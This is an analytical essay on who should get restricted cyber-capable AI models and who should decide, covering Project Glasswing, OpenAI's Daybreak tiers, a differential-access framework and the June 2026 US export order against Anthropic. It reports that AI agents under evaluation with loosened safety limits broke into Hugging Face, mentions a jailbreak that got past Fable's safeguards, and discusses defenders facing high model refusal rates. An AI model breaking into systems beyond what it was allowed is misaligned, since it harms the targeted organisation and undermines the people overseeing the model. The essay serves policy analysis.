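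Giving a model to partners and keeping it from everyone else are separate decisions that need separate tests. Researchers could measure what partners gained by running a restricted model and the best public one on the same code with the same budget. The two Firefox searches come close to this, but they differed in length and code version, and the second came after Mozilla had fixed the bugs the first had found.

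Researchers could also compare organisations that got access at different times. About 150 organisations joined Glasswing eight weeks after the first group, so they could serve as a comparison group for those eight weeks if both groups released the number of fixes they had installed. However, the groups already differed because Anthropic had chosen the first partners for their importance. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could avoid this problem by admitting them in random order.

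Neither comparison would show whether the head start made attackers' work harder. To test that, researchers could use GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level in some tests, to search widely used open-source programs as they stood in April. They could then count how many of the flaws it finds already had a patch on the day GLM-5.3 came out. If most did, defenders used the head start well, but if hardly any did, the restriction mainly delayed attackers. The old versions are public, so researchers would not need Anthropic's permission. They would have to exclude flaws whose fixes might be in GLM-5.3's training data, and they would still need figures from software makers to learn how many users had installed the patches by then.

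## Who should be given access

Anthropic estimates that far more defenders need the most advanced cyber tools than any programme has let in so far. Who should get access first is a separate question from who should decide, because a company, a government or an independent panel could apply the same criteria and reach the same list.

Four criteria matter most:

- Reach is the number of people who depend on the applicant's software or services.
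- Ability to repair means that the applicant can fix what the model finds, or get someone else to fix it.
- Ability to secure means that the applicant can keep outsiders and dishonest staff from using the model.
- Legitimate purpose means that the applicant wants the model for defence and will use it only on systems it has permission to test.

Reach and ability to repair determine how much good access would do, and the other two determine how much harm it might cause. Suppose a phone maker has 500 million users and already finds most of its serious flaws, so a better model would help it remove only another 2%. The model might help remove another 30% from a software library that reaches 50 million people and has never been searched properly. Multiplying reach by the extra share removed gives 10 million for the phone maker and 15 million for the library. If the library's maintainers can repair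 only a tenth of what the model finds, the library's figure falls to 1.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the largest organisation is not always the best choice, and why the choice can change once ability to repair is counted.

The criteria often conflict. The suppliers with the widest reach are also the most attractive targets for someone who wants to steal access. Volunteers with no security department maintain some of the most widely used code. Demanding strong proof of purpose keeps out some criminals but also favours established firms that have certificates and client references.

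### The differential-access framework

A framework called differential access turned similar criteria into a procedure in 2025, before any of these programmes existed. The term means shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers had mostly decided whether to release a capability by asking how criminals might misuse it, and rarely asked which defenders could use it safely. According to the framework, refusing everyone can produce an "offensive overhang", in which hostile states or thieves have a capability that defenders lack.

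Under the framework, a developer first measures what its model can do. It uses a scale from AISI, the British institute, that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area of cyber work counts, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. The developer then chooses between three approaches:

- Promote access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model widely and may also pay or train defenders to adopt it.
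- Manage access is for medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities. The developer checks identities, sets tiers and monitors use.
- Deny by default is for the highest risks, such as a model that would give poorly funded hackers the abilities of a state. Only a select few defenders get access, under continuous monitoring.

The developer must judge where the boundaries between the three approaches lie. Even under the strictest approach, the developer is supposed to look for ways to help defenders, such as letting them work under supervision or building a weaker tool for wider release.

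The next step is to rate the defenders on two scales, criticality and maturity. Criticality is close to what this section calls reach, and maturity combines an organisation's security with its capacity to adopt AI tools. Anyone who receives advanced capabilities should first meet a minimum standard, including reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour and a record of resolving incidents. Three kinds of defender then get priority.

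Keystone defenders score high on both scales. They include makers of operating systems, cloud companies, large security vendors and government cyber agencies. The framework profiles six outside government: Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. A year later, all six were launch partners of Project Glasswing, counting the Linux Foundation as Linux. According to the framework, such companies have strong reasons to adopt AI anyway, and researchers should study whether they need special help.

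Low-maturity critical actors are organisations, such as power and water companies, that many people depend on but that cannot easily use an advanced model. Their control systems may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, and few of their staff know AI. The framework therefore advises developers to give access to the firms that equip and protect these organisations. It also notes that the organisations often have simpler problems than unknown flaws. In all five infrastructure attacks it reviews, including the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the US, the main weakness was a badly configured system, such as a remote login without a second factor. A model that excels at finding zero-days would have done little to fix such weaknesses.

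Lower-criticality force multipliers are people and institutions that few others depend on directly but that can find flaws in anyone's software. They include independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and universities. Because they are numerous and hard to oversee, they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more capable or misuse increased.

The framework ends with four example schemes, which resemble what developers went on to build.

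| Scheme | Who gets access | What they do with it | Closest match in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established vendors | Build protective tools for operators such as power companies, with government support for testing | OpenAI's partner programme |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Many vetted researchers | Request exploits and similar work that filters block for everyone else | Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program |
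| Rapid response force | A small group of keystone defenders | Search their own software, ideally before release, and develop faster repairs | Project Glasswing |
| Attack testing as a service | Very few people at the organisation that runs the model | Simulate a state's attack on a defender's systems, or report flaws to the defender | OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel and Anthropic's OSS Scanner |

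The last match is only partial, since OpenAI and Anthropic sent maintainers reports of flaws and did not simulate attacks on them. Still, it shows that a defender can benefit from a model without access to it, which makes some of the hard cases below easier to decide.

The framework's main weakness is how it defines maturity. An organisation can be secure and quick to adopt a scanner, yet lack the engineers to fix what the scanner finds. This distinction probably seemed minor in 2025, but in the year since, maintainers have patched only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The framework should therefore rate an organisation's ability to fix flaws separately.

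### How developers have chosen

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it chose partners mainly by how many people an attack on their code could affect. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain the estimate. A count of people affected also does not distinguish losing a website for a day from losing clean water for a day, and does not measure how much access would improve the software's security.

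Security was only a minimum requirement. The announcement mentions no test of the ability to fix vulnerabilities, although Anthropic already considered patching part of the bottleneck. For its next expansions, Anthropic planned to prioritize more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

OpenAI objected to choosing defenders in this way. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which it wanted to automate over time. Individuals submitted a photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed, according to the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

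Objective checks treat strangers the same as friends of the company, and they can handle thousands of applicants. Requiring an identity document may also discourage misuse, because the developer knows whom to hold responsible. But the document doesn't show whether the applicant can repair software or whether anyone depends on that software.

OpenAI has also chosen recipients individually where the stakes were higher. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the permissive model it announced in the same post, first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. For its cybersecurity grants, it looked for teams with a record of both finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which directly tests their ability to repair. In SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, Ronald Lewis, who heads cybersecurity governance at the software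 security company Black Duck, compared OpenAI's approach to the way vendors have long sold advanced forensic tools to validated professionals under contract.

The two companies' access policies have since become more similar. Anthropic published the requirements for its October tiers, so anyone can read them before applying. An important remaining difference is that Anthropic admits independent researchers only to Defense Access, while OpenAI lets them apply for either Daybreak tier.

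### Governments and countries

National cyber agencies have great reach and usually good security, so both companies have admitted them. Besides ENISA, OpenAI has given its cyber models to the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine, which is under persistent cyberattack, uses Daybreak through its Ministry of Digital Transformation to look for flaws in civilian infrastructure and to develop and test fixes. NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, though that measures how much text the models processed, not how many flaws were fixed.

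National cybersecurity agencies rarely maintain the software they examine. When Poland's response team found flaws in MikroTik's routers, MikroTik had to write the fixes. If access requires the ability to get flaws fixed, an agency must therefore be able to persuade manufacturers to act, which a national authority can probably do better than most researchers.

Purpose is harder to judge. A government may want to fix a flaw in its own hospitals' software and exploit the same flaw in another country's. OpenAI supported a 2026 exercise, organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, in which participants built AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that can cover attack as well as defence. Even if an agency is given access for defensive work, its sister agencies may use what it learns for other purposes.

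Access has been uneven between countries. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) names fourteen countries outside the US that were included in Anthropic's June expansion: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only country on it that is not rich.

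Fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, received access weeks after the software industry body Nasscom and India's technology ministry held meetings to seek it. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations have publicly named the recipients. Secrecy may protect them, because anyone with access to such a model becomes a target, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the choice was sensible.

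Indians still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a product used worldwide, but they don't get the same benefit for software that Indian companies write mainly for India unless those companies have access themselves. Ranking software by its worldwide reach will tend to place such software low, even where it runs a country's banks or hospitals. In June, a US export-control order went further and made nationality a reason to deny access.

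### Five hard cases

The table rates five applicants who do well on some criteria and badly on others. The ratings are judgements about a typical case.

| Applicant | Reach | Ability to repair | Ability to secure | Legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who maintains a widely used library | Very high | High skill, little time | Uncertain | Easy to confirm from years of public work |
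| Hospital with no security staff | Local, but lives depend on it | Can install patches, cannot write them | Low | Easy to confirm |
| Penetration-testing firm with hundreds of clients | High, through its clients | Low: the clients make the repairs | Should be high, but one breach could expose many clients | The firm is easy to check, each test is not |
| Independent researcher | Depends on the software they choose | Low: the maintainer makes the repair | Varies widely | Hard to confirm without a record |
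| Direct competitor of the developer | Often very high | High | High | Defensive and commercial |

The volunteer who maintains an open-source project should have access, but should not have to use it. Open-source projects were already short of capacity before Glasswing. *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in March the bug bounty company HackerOne paused a programme that pays for flaws in widely used internet software, because AI-assisted research was finding them faster than maintainers could fix them. A more powerful search tool would add to that backlog. The volunteer may gain more from a tested patch, or from money to pay a second maintainer.

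When a service scans a project on the maintainer's behalf, the maintainer also has no powerful account to secure. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. The differential-access framework fits volunteer maintainers poorly. It classes them as critical with low maturity and recommends that this group work through suppliers, which volunteers don't have. Foundations that support open-source projects could take that role.

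If a hospital has no staff who can use the model or keep the login secure, access should go to the suppliers of its scanners and patient records software, who can fix their products, and to the people who install the fixes and correct unsafe settings. The hospital can't change the code itself, so an account would do it little good.

Developers have begun to work this way. *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes how Mythos 5 would reach hospitals, banks and utilities inside their existing security tools. OpenAI has started a pilot to train state and local defenders in the US, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The pilot runs through an organisation that shares information on threats and whose members include public hospitals,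 schools and utilities (OpenAI).

Subsidies alone will not solve the hospital's problem. OpenAI's $1 billion programme provides credits, access and training but no cash, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes. A hospital with no security staff cannot hire anyone with credits. Expressing interest also guarantees neither funding nor access, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. OpenAI has held meetings for utilities that serve more than half of the US population, but that figure measures only attendance, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes.

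Penetration-testing firms have a strong claim to access because their trained staff can use the model for hundreds of clients that could not use it safely themselves. One such firm, BreachLock (2026), announced in July that it had joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It joined because Claude blocks offensive security work by default.

Checking the firm once does not show that every test it runs will be legitimate. A client might ask it to attack a system that belongs to someone else, or a dishonest employee might invent a client. The developer should therefore ask how the firm records the system owner's permission before every test, and treat a weak answer as a reason to refuse access. The firm should also have to show that one stolen account would not expose all its clients. It can't repair their software, but it can agree to test it again after they repair it.

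An independent researcher's past work is the best available evidence for deciding whether to grant access. Someone who has reported flaws responsibly for years has shown skill and good intentions, and the developer can confirm this with the maintainers who received the reports. A newcomer could start with limited access and build a record. Reviewing past work takes more effort than checking an identity document, and it delays talented beginners, but a researcher's record is a better indication of what they will do with the model.

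A developer should give competitors access on the same terms as anyone else. Anthropic admitted Google to Glasswing at the start, although Google builds AI models that compete with Claude. Excluding Google would have left Chrome and Android without the model's help, which would have harmed their users.

Anthropic had little choice but to give access to a company as important as Google. The harder case is a small security company whose code scanner competes with Claude Security or OpenAI's Codex Security. If the developer refuses it access, few people will notice, and the developer gains a customer. The differential-access framework suggests that a third party could run the admissions process when an applicant competes with the developer.

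### Weakened models for defenders, open ones for attackers

Many defenders who do have access complain that the models refuse to help them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August they faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Attackers can avoid this problem by downloading an open-weight model and removing its refusals.

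The clearest example of restrictions hindering defenders came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Commercial services blocked the requests because they contained the attacker's commands and malicious code. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it usually takes days.

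Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, generalises from this case, complaining that attackers use whatever works, including stolen accounts and leaked models, while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audit. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he discloses a commercial interest in the access rules he argues for.

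Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up who works on security as a hobby, made a similar complaint in November after using an OpenAI model to find a severe flaw. Through Daybreak Blue, he gave GPT-5.6 Sol a body of code in which he had found a bug years earlier and asked for bugs at least as bad. Two hours later, it reported a flaw that could let an attacker take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, has issued a patch, and there is no known evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

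The journalist Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz thought OpenAI had since "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. Justicz also wondered what people could find with "less neutered" models. His claim that Blue got worse is one user's impression, but the discovery shows that a model can find a serious flaw under Blue's restrictions. This is consistent with Blue's 2.0% result on OpenAI's own test, which covered only the most sensitive requests.

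Justicz's case also supports the reply to his complaint. He told Fernholz that he joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. If OpenAI gave every Blue user the permissions of Red after such a light check, a criminal with a valid licence could get them too. Ondrejka accepts that an attacker can build an exploit with the same capability a defender uses to reconstruct one, and that a thief can steal a verified defender's login.

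OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, so a model may do harm that its user never intended. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated with loosened safety limits. The incident shows why removing restrictions can be dangerous, as well as why defenders want fewer of them.

Whether access should be restricted depends on the task, because open models have caught up with closed ones on some tasks but not others. Where open models are already good enough, as they are for reading attack logs, blocking access to a closed model mainly hinders criminals who lack the skill to run an open one themselves. Developers should therefore relax restrictions task by task, and keep them longest for finding unknown flaws in well-protected software.

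Defenders also need to get access in time to respond to an attack. Blue covers incident response, but OpenAI introduced it almost a month after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's review of an application can take days, which is slow for a company with an intruder in its network. Organisations that expect to need access should apply before an attack. Developers could also keep an emergency route open for known security teams.

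### The advantage of going first

Selecting by reach favours large firms because they have the most users. In May, The Hacker News reported that Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were already building OpenAI's capabilities into their work. Several of these companies sell security products, so early access can help them improve those products as well as protect the systems they run.

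The differential-access framework anticipated this problem, warning that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and might lead to legal action, and that favouring particular defenders may raise antitrust issues. Where companies want legal protection to cooperate on security, it advises governments to draft that protection so that it does not unduly favour established firms. These are warnings about possible harms, not documented cases of firms losing business because a developer refused them access.

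There is a good argument for giving security vendors access first, because a vendor that protects thousands of customers can spread a better defence faster than thousands of separate applications could. But this is a reason to admit vendors in general, not to give one vendor a model months before a rival of similar quality. A start-up with ten employees also has little time to lobby for access, as companies did to get into Glasswing.

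In late August, more than 100 technology and cybersecurity companies published an open letter calling for collective action on the availability of AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). OpenAI signed the letter, although it controls access to some of the most important of these tools. A week later, it pledged $1 billion to bring its cybersecurity tools to essential services.

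Applicants also need money, even where everyone is eligible. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, and OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. A bank can afford this, but a volunteer or a small security firm depends on credits that an AI developer gives out at its discretion. So a programme that gives everyone the same chance of approval can still leave most of the searching to rich organisations.

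Developers could reduce the advantage of early access by admitting comparable firms on the same day. They could also tell rejected applicants which criterion they failed. The framework urges developers to be open about how they choose participants, partly because security researchers have long valued openness and may otherwise distrust the arrangement.

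## Who has the authority to decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have mostly decided for themselves which models to hold back and which defenders may use them. In June 2026 the US government took that decision away from Anthropic for eighteen days and also approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. A legislature could instead give the power to a public body and set rules for its use, or an independent organisation could decide.

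A good decider knows enough to judge the risk, gains little from judging it wrongly, and answers to someone who can correct its mistakes.

### The developer

A developer usually knows its model better than anyone else. It can test the model without safeguards, watch how customers use it, and close one account without shutting down the whole service. It knows less about attackers. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign military has started using the model, and may be unable to tell the developer how it knows.

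A developer has reason to be cautious because a serious attack carried out with its model would damage its reputation. Anthropic gave up sales in April by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, although no law required that. But caution costs more in lost revenue once a product is on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the company had also confidentially filed by then to sell shares to the public. A company in that position is under pressure to treat a reported weakness as minor, even if its engineers are honest.

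The case for letting the developer decide is weakest on accountability. A hospital or researcher turned down by Anthropic or OpenAI can apply again, but only to the same company. Members of the public, who would suffer most from a bad release, have no say. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. Its June statement said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

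### Eighteen days in June

In May the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before developers released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of products, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. It asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

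On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners and Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version, to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. In Dawn's account, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release. No public document shows which account is right.

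On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the government at first referred only to a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its cloud division was a launch partner of Project Glasswing. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

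On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

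The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable's users lost access at about 10 p.m. The law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

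White House officials initially told *WIRED* that they would allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said that might be impossible. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was delaying defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

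On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lau and colleagues put the list at roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", but *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) notes that it was unclear which organisations were included. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline, and Glasswing partners outside the US were still cut off.

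Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, citing Reuters, gives his account of what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks associated with the models without waiting for others to report them
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

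Commerce kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable returned on 1 July. The second commitment matters most for later decisions because it gives the government a role in releasing models that did not yet exist, based on a letter to one company.

### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented the government's case. He said a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users the equivalent of a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic would have avoided the order if it had taken the report seriously.

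Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested weaker models on the same material, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also demonstrated one exploit, which all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce.

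Anthropic's account is more convincing, mainly because it names the models, which gives others something to check. The government has published no evidence for its version. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents. But Anthropic chose her to read it and had a large commercial interest in her conclusion. Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason not to harm the company needlessly, which makes Amazon's concern more credible but does not show the danger was serious.

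The way the dispute ended does not settle the question either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. That is far less than the guarantee officials first demanded. If weaker models could do the same things, the classifier also did little to limit what an attacker could achieve. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which shut Fable down. If Anthropic's account is correct, the department's own testers thought well of the original safeguards.

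Even on the government's version of the facts, the order was too broad. The jailbreak bypassed the filter on Fable, the public version. Mythos 5 went only to partners that Anthropic had vetted, so a flaw in Fable's filter was no reason to withdraw Mythos from them. The government could have asked Anthropic to withdraw only Fable. It seems to have recognised this eventually, since it restored Mythos to some partners four days before it allowed Fable back.

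Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score close to zero on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about, although the companies writing it will also be judged by it.

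### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

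Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreign nationals, including, for example, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

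A more basic difficulty is that customers never receive the model. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Handing over the model weights would probably qualify. The Harvard essay calls it a stretch to treat a reply to a prompt the same way. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

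The department could answer that access gradually transfers the technology. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the rules do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the US as an export.

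Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's reply might contain such information. This would justify controls on certain replies more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

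Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The company argues in its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little left to block. If Lutnick uses the power he reserved to reimpose them, he will be relying on a contested reading of the law.

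### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

While Fable was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

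OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on 26 June. About 20 partners were due to get access, according to Quartz (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving each customer individually. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, and no order required it to, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models within a day. After that shutdown, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the US now had a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would defy the White House.

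Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like the idea of "the government picking the customers". Testing a model and choosing its customers require different knowledge. CAISI can measure what a model can do, but to choose well among banks, hospitals and security firms, officials would also need to know which of them can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Nothing suggests that the two White House offices had that information. Officials who choose customers also decide which companies get a commercial advantage, and the companies left out have no public criteria they can use to challenge the choice. Altman was also defending OpenAI's own power to choose customers, which the company wanted to keep.

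OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The delay was short, and Altman did not complain about how it ended. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, was harsher, saying that the requirements for approval kept changing and were secret "even to the administration itself".

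### Agencies that use the models they restrict

On 5 June, a week before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed a presidential memorandum that committed the government to giving its national security staff the most capable AI models "without delay". Lau and colleagues report that the memorandum also told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Many people thought this was aimed at Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court.

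The government therefore wanted fewer limits on its own use of these models while restricting everyone else's. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that businesses abroad could lose American tools their work depends on.

Access within the government was uneven as well. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after Glasswing began. DiMolfetta (2026) also reports, in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. The executive order of 2 June had made CISA one of the agencies responsible for developing tests of such models, so for about a week it had that job without full access to the model that had prompted the tests.

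The NSA had a similar role in the testing, and Baran reports that its reviewers were among those who raised concerns about Fable. The agency was also a customer. Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) links to an earlier Nextgov report that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June amid the supply-chain dispute. Other parts may have kept some access, since the agency reportedly held a limited waiver for Mythos. Some of the people best qualified to judge a defensive tool therefore lost access to it because of a dispute over the terms of military contracts.

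### The case for the executive branch

The executive knows things that companies do not, because it has intelligence on foreign attackers and can compare the models of competing developers. Its greatest advantage is that it can act quickly. If the Amazon report had described a way for anyone with an account to use Fable as a weapon, a decision within 24 hours would have been far better than a hearing three months later. In the commentary *The Anthropic episode*, European law professor Christakis allows that the order may have reflected a real security concern, and argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe.

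Officials also do not earn money when a model sells, but they can have other motives. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* observes that a government can use the same controls to protect its own industries or gain leverage in a dispute, without claiming that this happened to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against simple revenge, since it applied to a company that was not fighting with the Pentagon. It also matches an official's earlier statement to Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

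Nobody outside the government can tell which motive decided the matter, because Lutnick gave no reasons that others could test. This is the most serious objection to leaving the power with the executive. Voters, Congress and the courts are supposed to hold an administration to account, but voters cannot judge a secret letter, and the controls ended less than two weeks after the lawsuit against them was filed. Allied countries have even less recourse. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban included cyber defenders at international partners and that the first organisations to get Mythos back were all American.

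### A body acting under a statute

A statute could preserve the government's knowledge and ability to act while limiting how it uses its power to restrict a model. It could give a public body access to both classified intelligence and the developer's test results. It could also protect the body's leaders from dismissal over an unpopular decision, and deny the power to restrict a model to departments that are negotiating to buy it. Above all, it could specify what the body must prove and who can overturn its decisions.

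In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), dated 3 August, five senators called for such a law and put nine questions to the administration. The questions cover what was missing in June. The senators asked what standards officials apply, what legal authority they have and which agency decides. They asked whether a company gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and an appeal. They also asked how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make, including informal requests backed by the threat of a penalty. That question applies to the negotiations over GPT-5.6. The senators warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will remain available may choose a Chinese one.

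Amodei had proposed something similar shortly before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors judged unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He has an interest in the proposal, since an established company may be able to afford such a process more easily than a start-up. But it would also let the government block Anthropic's own products.

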